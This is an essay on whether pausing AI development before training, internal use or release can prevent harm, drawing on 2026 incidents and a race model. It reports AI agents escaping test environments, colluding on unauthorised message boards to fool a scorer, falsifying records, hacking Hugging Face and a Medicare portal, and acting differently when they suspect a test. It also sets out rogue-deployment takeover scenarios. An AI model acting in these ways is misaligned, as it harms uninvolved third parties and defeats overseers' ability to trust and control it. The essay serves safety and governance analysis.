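In July OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. To see the most they could do, it ran them without the filters that protect its public products and reduced their tendency to refuse. The test environment had no direct internet access, but OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

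*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from the week of 7 to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages. One agent had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and had set up a message board. Within hours more than 50 others were posting there, and they soon had a general method for producing the right answer to any task in the test.

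The agents continued past that point because they expected an automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They spent days on joint projects to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, most often to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had initially given a simpler explanation, that the models were trying to get the test's solutions.

Cotra adds details from the investigation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents ended their own runs early to gain information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what they were doing. These falsifications were small trials and easy to spot. They were apparently meant mainly to fool the scorer rather than people, though people would have read the same records.

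Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish without human direction. (The January and June break-ins happened earlier but came to light later.) Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal, though he wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. Cotra's personal view is that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is an impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved, and readers of the post questioned how a swarm would get the rest of the way. The incident does show that, before any customer has used it, a model can do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

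Most of the attack activity came from an internal prototype, and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, so a rule requiring models to be examined before release would never have applied to it.

Agents had also been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before the test, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed did not cover either. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation* objected to this, and also objected that the investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. One reader wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Given these limits, the findings are probably best read as a minimum.

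Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the incidents to a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, which left the test machines connected to the internet although Claude had been told they were not. When the models found real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), all of this happened before deployment.

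Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs to find these cases but missed a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it happened in January and came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in the first three cases. Testers remove those safeguards on purpose, so a model may be less restrained before release than after it. Cybersecurity tests also reward persistence, and companies run them many thousands of times. If a company uses a waiting period to run more of these tests, it increases the danger unless it also improves containment.

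Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how it tried to do that. It paused cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. It now asks outside testers to do the following:

- seal the test environment and check the seal before each evaluation
- confirm that the tasks have a solution, since models facing impossible tasks look for other ways through
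- order the model to stay off the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet
- watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds

These steps are sensible, and some are so basic that it is revealing they were missing. But government testing doesn't remove the problem, as the UK institute's incident with Mythos 5 shows. The testers there had deliberately given the model internet access.

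### Harm from use inside the company

The Medicare breach happened during ordinary work. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into another agency's statistics portal and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

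OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to an address for tip-offs from the public. A hold of 24 hours, or even six weeks, would have ended before the company knew about the breach.

Anthropic found milder cases of the same kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

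- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The public had been able to use Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, so release evidently doesn't end the danger from a company's own use of its models.

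A model used inside an AI company can also do harm there that outsiders don't see. Anthropic's April risk update on Mythos Preview discusses the possibility that a model could use its access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Tampering during a hold could affect the evidence the company would use to decide whether to end the hold.

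The evidence for this danger is less direct. Anthropic has published simulations in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled transcripts. But a simulation shows what a model will do in a staged setting, and researchers choose settings likely to produce a result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at the risk from agents used inside AI companies, including whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that run without the company's authority. It also documented dozens of real incidents of misbehaviour across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

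Cotra expects frontier agents to be capable of a rogue deployment within about six months of the August report. In the worst case, the rogue agents would weaken the monitoring, bring newer models into the group, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. Each step depends on the one before, and people could notice at any step. But every step happens before a public release or independently of one, so a release hold would not prevent any of them.

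### Theft before release

A thief can steal a model before its release, because the weights exist as soon as training produces them. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older essay from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a company may hold a model back because tests have shown it to be dangerous. That model then stays on the company's servers, and it is worth more to a thief than a model anyone can rent.

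Anthropic decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Fewer people and programs now have standing access to the weights, and Anthropic's computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Researchers from the start-up Cathedral nevertheless got inside the company, according to an October report that Westover cites. Copying a frontier model's weights would take much more than getting inside, but a hostile government would have more time and money than a start-up.

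The research methods that Westover worries about are harder to protect than model weights, because a better training method may fit on a few pages or in an employee's memory. Holding back a model does not protect these methods. Westover concedes that there is a case for continuing development until AI can help secure a company's systems, and pausing then. Until that point, the company would have to rely on its existing security.

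### Gains after release

Release adds the harm that customers cause, intentionally or not. It also gives many more people a chance to improve the model. They can connect it to tools, write software that breaks a job into steps and feeds them to the model, or have it try a problem many times and pick the best answer. If they have the weights, they can train it further.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, estimated how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get such gains on the same benchmark. Most of the techniques it surveyed matched the effect of using more than five times as much, and some more than 20 times. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

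This is a problem for rules that depend on computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level at which Belfield's scheme would begin. A twentyfold gain would make it perform like a model trained with 2 × 10^26, twice that level. The comparison holds only for the tasks the technique improves, and gains from several techniques don't simply multiply. Still, a regulator who assessed the model only before release would have judged a weaker system than the one people later used.

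In an experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, researchers further trained a large Claude model on 80 real training exercises in which a model could earn a reward by cheating. In simulations afterwards, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before that training, it had behaved much better in the cybersecurity simulations. Even an accurate safety assessment of the earlier version would have been out of date once the training was over.

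The Hugging Face attack suggests that models also gain capability when many copies can communicate. The agents shared discoveries, divided the work and passed unfinished projects to one another. Benchmarks that score one agent at a time don't measure this, and customers increasingly run agents in groups.

A developer can respond to later gains in capability by restricting access, as long as it has kept the weights private. But CFG predicts that models will keep learning while people use them. There would then be no finished version to test, and no distinct upgrade that a developer could hold back.

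### What a clean test result is worth

Every conditional hold relies on tests, and in July 2026 tests of what models can do proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the benchmarks had not shown that the models would do it unasked, to cheat on a test.

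Tests can still underestimate a model's ability. The testers may give the model too little time, leave out a tool it needs or word the prompt badly. The task may also be faulty. One reader of the Hugging Face investigation quotes its estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs in OpenAI's test could not be attacked by the intended route. A model that scored 60% on such a test without cheating might have solved every solvable task, but a careless reader would conclude that it had plenty of room to improve.

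Cheating distorts scores the other way. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". A high score may then reflect skill at cheating, which is also worrying but isn't what the testers set out to measure.

Tests of behaviour are less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic measured a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, which generally complied better with safety expectations once it suspected a test. Upstox, which quotes this finding, also reports that Anthropic did not think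 the effect was hiding important problems, since the company had better tests and could also examine the model's inner workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the true rate. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised a test. But Anthropic suspected that Haiku 4.5 remained aware of being tested even when it did not say so, in which case counting its remarks would understate how often it recognised tests.

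Anthropic's July incidents are the reverse case. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, believed it, and so attacked real organisations. A model that treats tests as harmless games is dangerous if it can't reliably tell a test from the real world. Making tests more realistic, the usual remedy for models that spot them, could make this confusion more common.

A clean test result can give fair assurance that a model working alone, with known tools, lacks a particular skill, provided the testers tried hard to bring it out. It gives much less assurance about how the model will behave, and almost none about what other people will add to it later.

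### Which hold covers which danger

The table shows what each hold prevents while it lasts, assuming that the developer keeps to it.

| Hold placed before | Harm during tests | Harm from internal use | Theft | Misuse by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Prevented | Prevented | Weights protected, methods not | Prevented |
| Internal use | Not prevented | Prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |
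| Public release | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |
| A major upgrade | Not prevented | Prevented for the new version only | Not prevented | Prevented for the new abilities only |

Only a hold before training covers most of the dangers, which is the main argument for development licences. It is also the most expensive hold, and it leaves the least to test because the model doesn't exist yet. Continuous supervision could fill part of the gap. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company, where they would examine the training process as well as finished models. Such evaluators might have noticed unauthorised message boards in May.

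Release still matters. People usually respond to the incidents of 2026 by arguing that release multiplies exposure, and for misuse they are plainly right. If one person in 100,000 would use a powerful model for a serious attack, a company with 5,000 employees probably has no such person on its staff, but a product with 100 million users has about 1,000. Release also puts the model into hospitals, banks and power companies, where its developer can't simply switch off the machine the model is working on.

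The reply is weaker for harm that a model does by itself. OpenAI's security review covered billions of runs inside the company, many of them presumably with fewer safeguards than the public gets. A rare fault may therefore have had many chances to appear before release, even though release brings in new people and new settings. Anthropic's November hold on general releases fits the reason the company gave, that its misuse filters were not good enough yet, but the same hold would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

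## Does the wait survive competition?

A hold before training would prevent most of these harms, but it gives rivals the most time to catch up. While a company waits, its customers, investors and researchers can move to whichever company is ahead. The company may also lose influence over how the technology develops, which matters most to a company that thinks it is more careful than the others.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post made that point with numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and only 60% when someone else does, then stopping while others continue is a bad bet for Anthropic. Waiting is less of a gamble than stopping. Suppose it would raise the chance of success under Anthropic from 80% to 85% but might lose the company its lead to a rival. If the risk of losing the lead is 10%, the overall chance of success is 82.5%, so waiting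 is better than building quickly. If the risk is 25%, the overall chance is about 79%, so waiting is slightly worse. The weak part of this reasoning is the 60%, because every company can believe that its rivals are the reckless ones.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the choice between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

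A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper limit *µ* measures how much skill counts. When *µ* is high, cutting corners rarely changes who wins. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

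Take two teams that know each other's strength, with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.2. The second team could match that score by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but winning that way would be worth only 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. It therefore has no reason to compete, and the leader wins with a 40% chance of disaster. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by undercutting it. In general, with a lead of Δ, the leader's safety level is

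s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, the leader in this example would cut its safety to 0.3 and run a 70% risk. If its lead were 0.5 instead of 0.3, and enmity stayed at 0.5, it could take every precaution and still win. A leader in this model waits when its lead is large compared with its rivals' dislike of losing.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the chance of disaster averaged over the teams' possible capabilities. The table uses *µ* = 1 except in the last row.

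| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More information makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn that they have reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. A team that doesn't know even its own capability can only choose a level of risk that suits the average case.

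Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At *µ* = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

The model is heavily simplified. It has one finish line and one choice of safety level, and every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are. Real companies disagree about the danger, and some of their leaders think it is small. Precautions in the model only hold a team back, while real customers will pay for an agent that stays within its instructions. A disaster can happen only when the winner finishes, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Armstrong and colleagues suggest some refinements, such as uncertain information and levels of enmity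 that vary between teams. The model's percentages are no use as forecasts, but it is still useful for showing that a leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Outside testers had six months to test GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was then preparing to release.

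OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation probably explains part of the drop in testing time, since computers can run thousands of test questions overnight. It helps less with faults that a person finds only after weeks of trying unusual things. OpenAI spent 25 days working on Astra's safeguards in August 2026, which is much longer than the shortened testing periods but still far less time than GPT-4 got.

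### How the waits compare with the leads

In a paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the next table, "a few months" means three.

| Wait | Length | Share of a 3-month lead over an American rival | Share of a 6-to-12-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
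| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with capability research | 14 days | 15% | 4–8% |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | 6 weeks | 46% | 12–23% |
| The research wait Amodei wants in law | 60–90 days | 66–99% | 16–49% |
| The pause in the 2023 open letter | 6 months | 200% | 50–100% |

The comparison is rough because a wait can set a developer back by more or less than its own length. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay of pretraining delays research by only days, while the 14-day wait, because it repeats, delays it by two weeks or more. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That may be true of the delay to Anthropic's next product, but it seems to overstate how much research progress the company lost.

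The third column matters only if a company waits alone. A rule that binds every American company leaves the gaps between them roughly unchanged, so the limit on the wait becomes the American lead over China. On these figures, the 60-to-90-day wait fits within that lead, but a six-month pause might use all of it.

Amodei is also an interested party, since a close race is a good reason for Anthropic not to stop alone and for the export controls he favours. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in the summer that models with published weights, many of them Chinese, were closing the gap. But the reader who offered the 80% and 60% figures thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy. Neither gives a figure for the gap. Outsiders also mostly compare the models on sale, which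 leaves out those the leading companies were holding back.

### Waiting without an agreement

Despite these pressures, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work or releases in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next pretraining run, though no law required them to.

The delays were easier to bear because they overlapped. The same reader pointed out that Anthropic announced its six-week delay after a summer and autumn in which safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long. OpenAI's pauses mostly came after a model had broken into something or failed a test. After incidents like those, even a selfish company has reason to wait, since another break-in could bring lawsuits or a government ban.

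Competition still seems to have set the length of the waits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that the 14 days Anthropic adopted are much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei thinks the law should require of everyone. It links the difference to investor pressure. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay. The company had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had dipped below the offer price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the morning of 30 November they stood at $98.85, up about 8%, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors view such delays, and this delay was short. OpenAI instead postponed its own share offering. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Altman's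 explanation that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards caution, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Setting an example works best when the company doing it is in the lead, but Amodei thinks it also works to some extent from behind.

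There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's own account. OpenAI had its own framework within three months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, and twelve companies had one by 2025. But the frameworks that spread were mostly weak, and Anthropic itself dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Companies seem to copy practices more readily when they require little sacrifice. A candidate may turn down a job because the company lacks safety tests, but seems less likely to do so because it released its last model too soon, especially if much of the pay is in shares.

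In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a company doesn't lose by stopping first. He thinks the situation is dangerous enough for a single company to be right to stop, and that its example would make it easier for others to stop. He adds that this depends on the size of the danger and isn't true of every race. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded, but was less confident in his disagreement than two weeks earlier. Irving's argument resembles Carlsmith's example of two countries that each prefer to wait if the other waits. The argument fails if the next company thinks the danger is exaggerated, because that company would see the stop as a chance to get ahead.

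### From a petition to an accord

Companies and their staff spent much of 2026 looking for a way to slow down together. Anthropic had already given up its promise to stop alone. On 4 June, according to Axios, it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces it in full. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They write that every company and country is under heavy pressure not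 to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. The tools are for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter doesn't specify what would make a slowdown necessary, how large it should be or who would decide, so people who disagree about all three could easily sign. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

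Support varied by company, though. By one count on the first day, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Musk's company xAI was conspicuously missing. Willison gives a later total of 1,324 signatures. Soares, of MIRI, thought the letter was good by the standards of 2024 but too soft. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

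In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, quoting each company's written promise to stop if its safety measures could not keep up and asking them to honour it. OpenAI had by then restricted work on Astra, but none of the three companies announced the general halt that Sanders wanted.

On Saturday 12 September the heads of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Berkowitz, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, whose company had been missing from the July letter, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but its details needed work. Only Amodei's essay contained a commitment, which was to let outside evaluators into the company.

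Trump's adviser David Sacks responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that they were after favourable regulation or trying to influence the election. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also criticises the companies, but for a different reason. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Both companies did later hold models back, which partly meets Sacks's challenge. Karpf's objection still applies, because each company chose what to delay and for how long.

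On 29 September the White House produced a joint document. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train frontier models:

- monitoring of models' abilities and alignment, during training as well as use
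- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord covers the period before release, when the worst incidents of the summer happened. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may build models, and nobody can enforce them, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves", and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside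 systems. If that report is right, it is not enough for an internal team to find problems, and the accord depends heavily on its outside auditors and board committees.

### What makes an agreement hard

Competition law is the first obstacle, as it was for Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause. Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company may wait on its own and hope that others follow, which is roughly what happened in the autumn, but agreeing with its competitors to wait would be legally risky.

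The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, suggests a way around this through section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants some protection from antitrust claims. The industry group he proposes would share safety practices, pay for independent testing, collect incident reports, monitor internal deployment and run a procedure for coordinated delays. The exemption would be too narrow to cover price-fixing. This looks like the quickest legal route, but the largest companies would be writing rules that also suit them, and smaller rivals would have good reason to complain.

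Each company also needs to know that the others are waiting. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. They would examine models and training, report incidents, and check whether the company keeps its commitments. Amodei compares them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. An evaluator could see whether a new model was already writing research code on the fifth day of a 14-day wait, which no one could learn from published dates. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

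Having evaluators at only one company doesn't create a pact, however, because Anthropic's rivals can learn that it is waiting while it learns nothing about them. The accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator at every signatory, but not for employee-like access. Evaluators also lack a bank supervisor's legal powers, so an AI company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave.

The race model suggests that better information about rivals can make the leader take more risks. If so, evaluators could do harm by revealing how close the others are. METR's published finding that AI help had nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improve is information a rival would want. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting on compliance rather than capability, for example by confirming that a company kept to its 14 days without saying what the model can do. But Armstrong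 and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder the trust companies need to reach an agreement.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would be easier to check. In one version, a company must spend at least 70% of its computing on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors would only check that the company publishes all the code and results from the 25%, with a few exceptions, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety work. A company that hid capability research in that 25% would have to publish it where rivals could use it, so competition would help to enforce the rule. An even simpler version, meant as a stopgap, would require a company to use all its computing for customers.

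An agreement among a few companies to wait cannot cover models whose weights others have published. Once a developer has released a model for download, nobody can make its users wait, and a frontier company that holds back its own model may lose customers to a free one that is nearly as good. The rebuilding of GPT-2 in 2019 showed how little one company achieves by holding back a model when others can publish. Anthropic has warned of attacks using open-weight models but, according to Willison, says it has never advocated banning them.

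Followers can also copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation shortens any lead that depends on a model already on sale, but it also makes delaying a public release less damaging to a company than it seems. The company gives up sales but keeps more of its lead, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query.

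### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Berkowitz quotes the limit Amodei himself places on pacing, which is that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". Sacks and others go further and argue that any slowdown helps an adversary that doesn't share American scruples, and Berkowitz observes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart at the time.

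Lifland and colleagues reply that slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

Suppose the US is nine months ahead and cuts its pace in half for a year, so that it makes six months' worth of progress. If Chinese developers depend on nobody, they make a full year's progress and the lead shrinks to three months. If half of their progress comes from copying, and that half slows along with the American frontier, they make nine months' progress and the lead is still six months. In general, with a lead of *L* months and a share *k* of Chinese progress that depends on the US, American companies can give up

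L / (1 − k)

months of progress before China draws level. At *k* = 0 this is Amodei's limit. At *k* = 0.5 it is twice as long, or 12 to 24 months on Amodei's estimate of the lead. That would leave room for every wait in the table above.

The reply also has limits. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, so *k* probably falls as the gap closes. A determined government with less to copy could also spend more on its own research. Better security or a crackdown on distillation, which most supporters of pacing also want, would lower *k* too. That would widen the American lead at first, but a later slowdown would then do less to slow China. Without a good estimate of *k*, nobody can say how much extra time this effect would provide, though it is hard to believe that *k* is zero when American companies complain so loudly about copying.

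*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and engineering talent also matter. China might also react badly to an overwhelming American advantage. And if AI becomes powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant, it isn't clear why the US would still control it.

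These objections are good reasons not to treat a few months' lead as decisive, but they are weaker for some abilities. A country with a model that finds flaws in other countries' software gains an advantage as soon as it uses the model, whatever the state of its factories, and could do a great deal of damage in six months. The risk of a slowdown therefore depends on which abilities it delays, and a general measure of who is ahead in AI doesn't show that.

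Proposals also differ on whether an American or an international agreement should come first. Hammond would solve the problem among American companies and leave China for later. Lifland and colleagues now also suggest starting with American rules and extending them abroad as early as possible, although their Plan A has the two countries agree first. Starting with American rules is quicker, but it uses up some of the lead before anyone knows whether China will join.

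The two governments have begun to talk. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Trump said in May that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", including on biological, nuclear and cyber risks. During Xi's visit to the US in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds this but wants to keep export controls on chips. A hotline lets one government hear about an accident in the other's laboratories, but it doesn't let either check how fast the other's companies are training models, which a shared slowdown would require.
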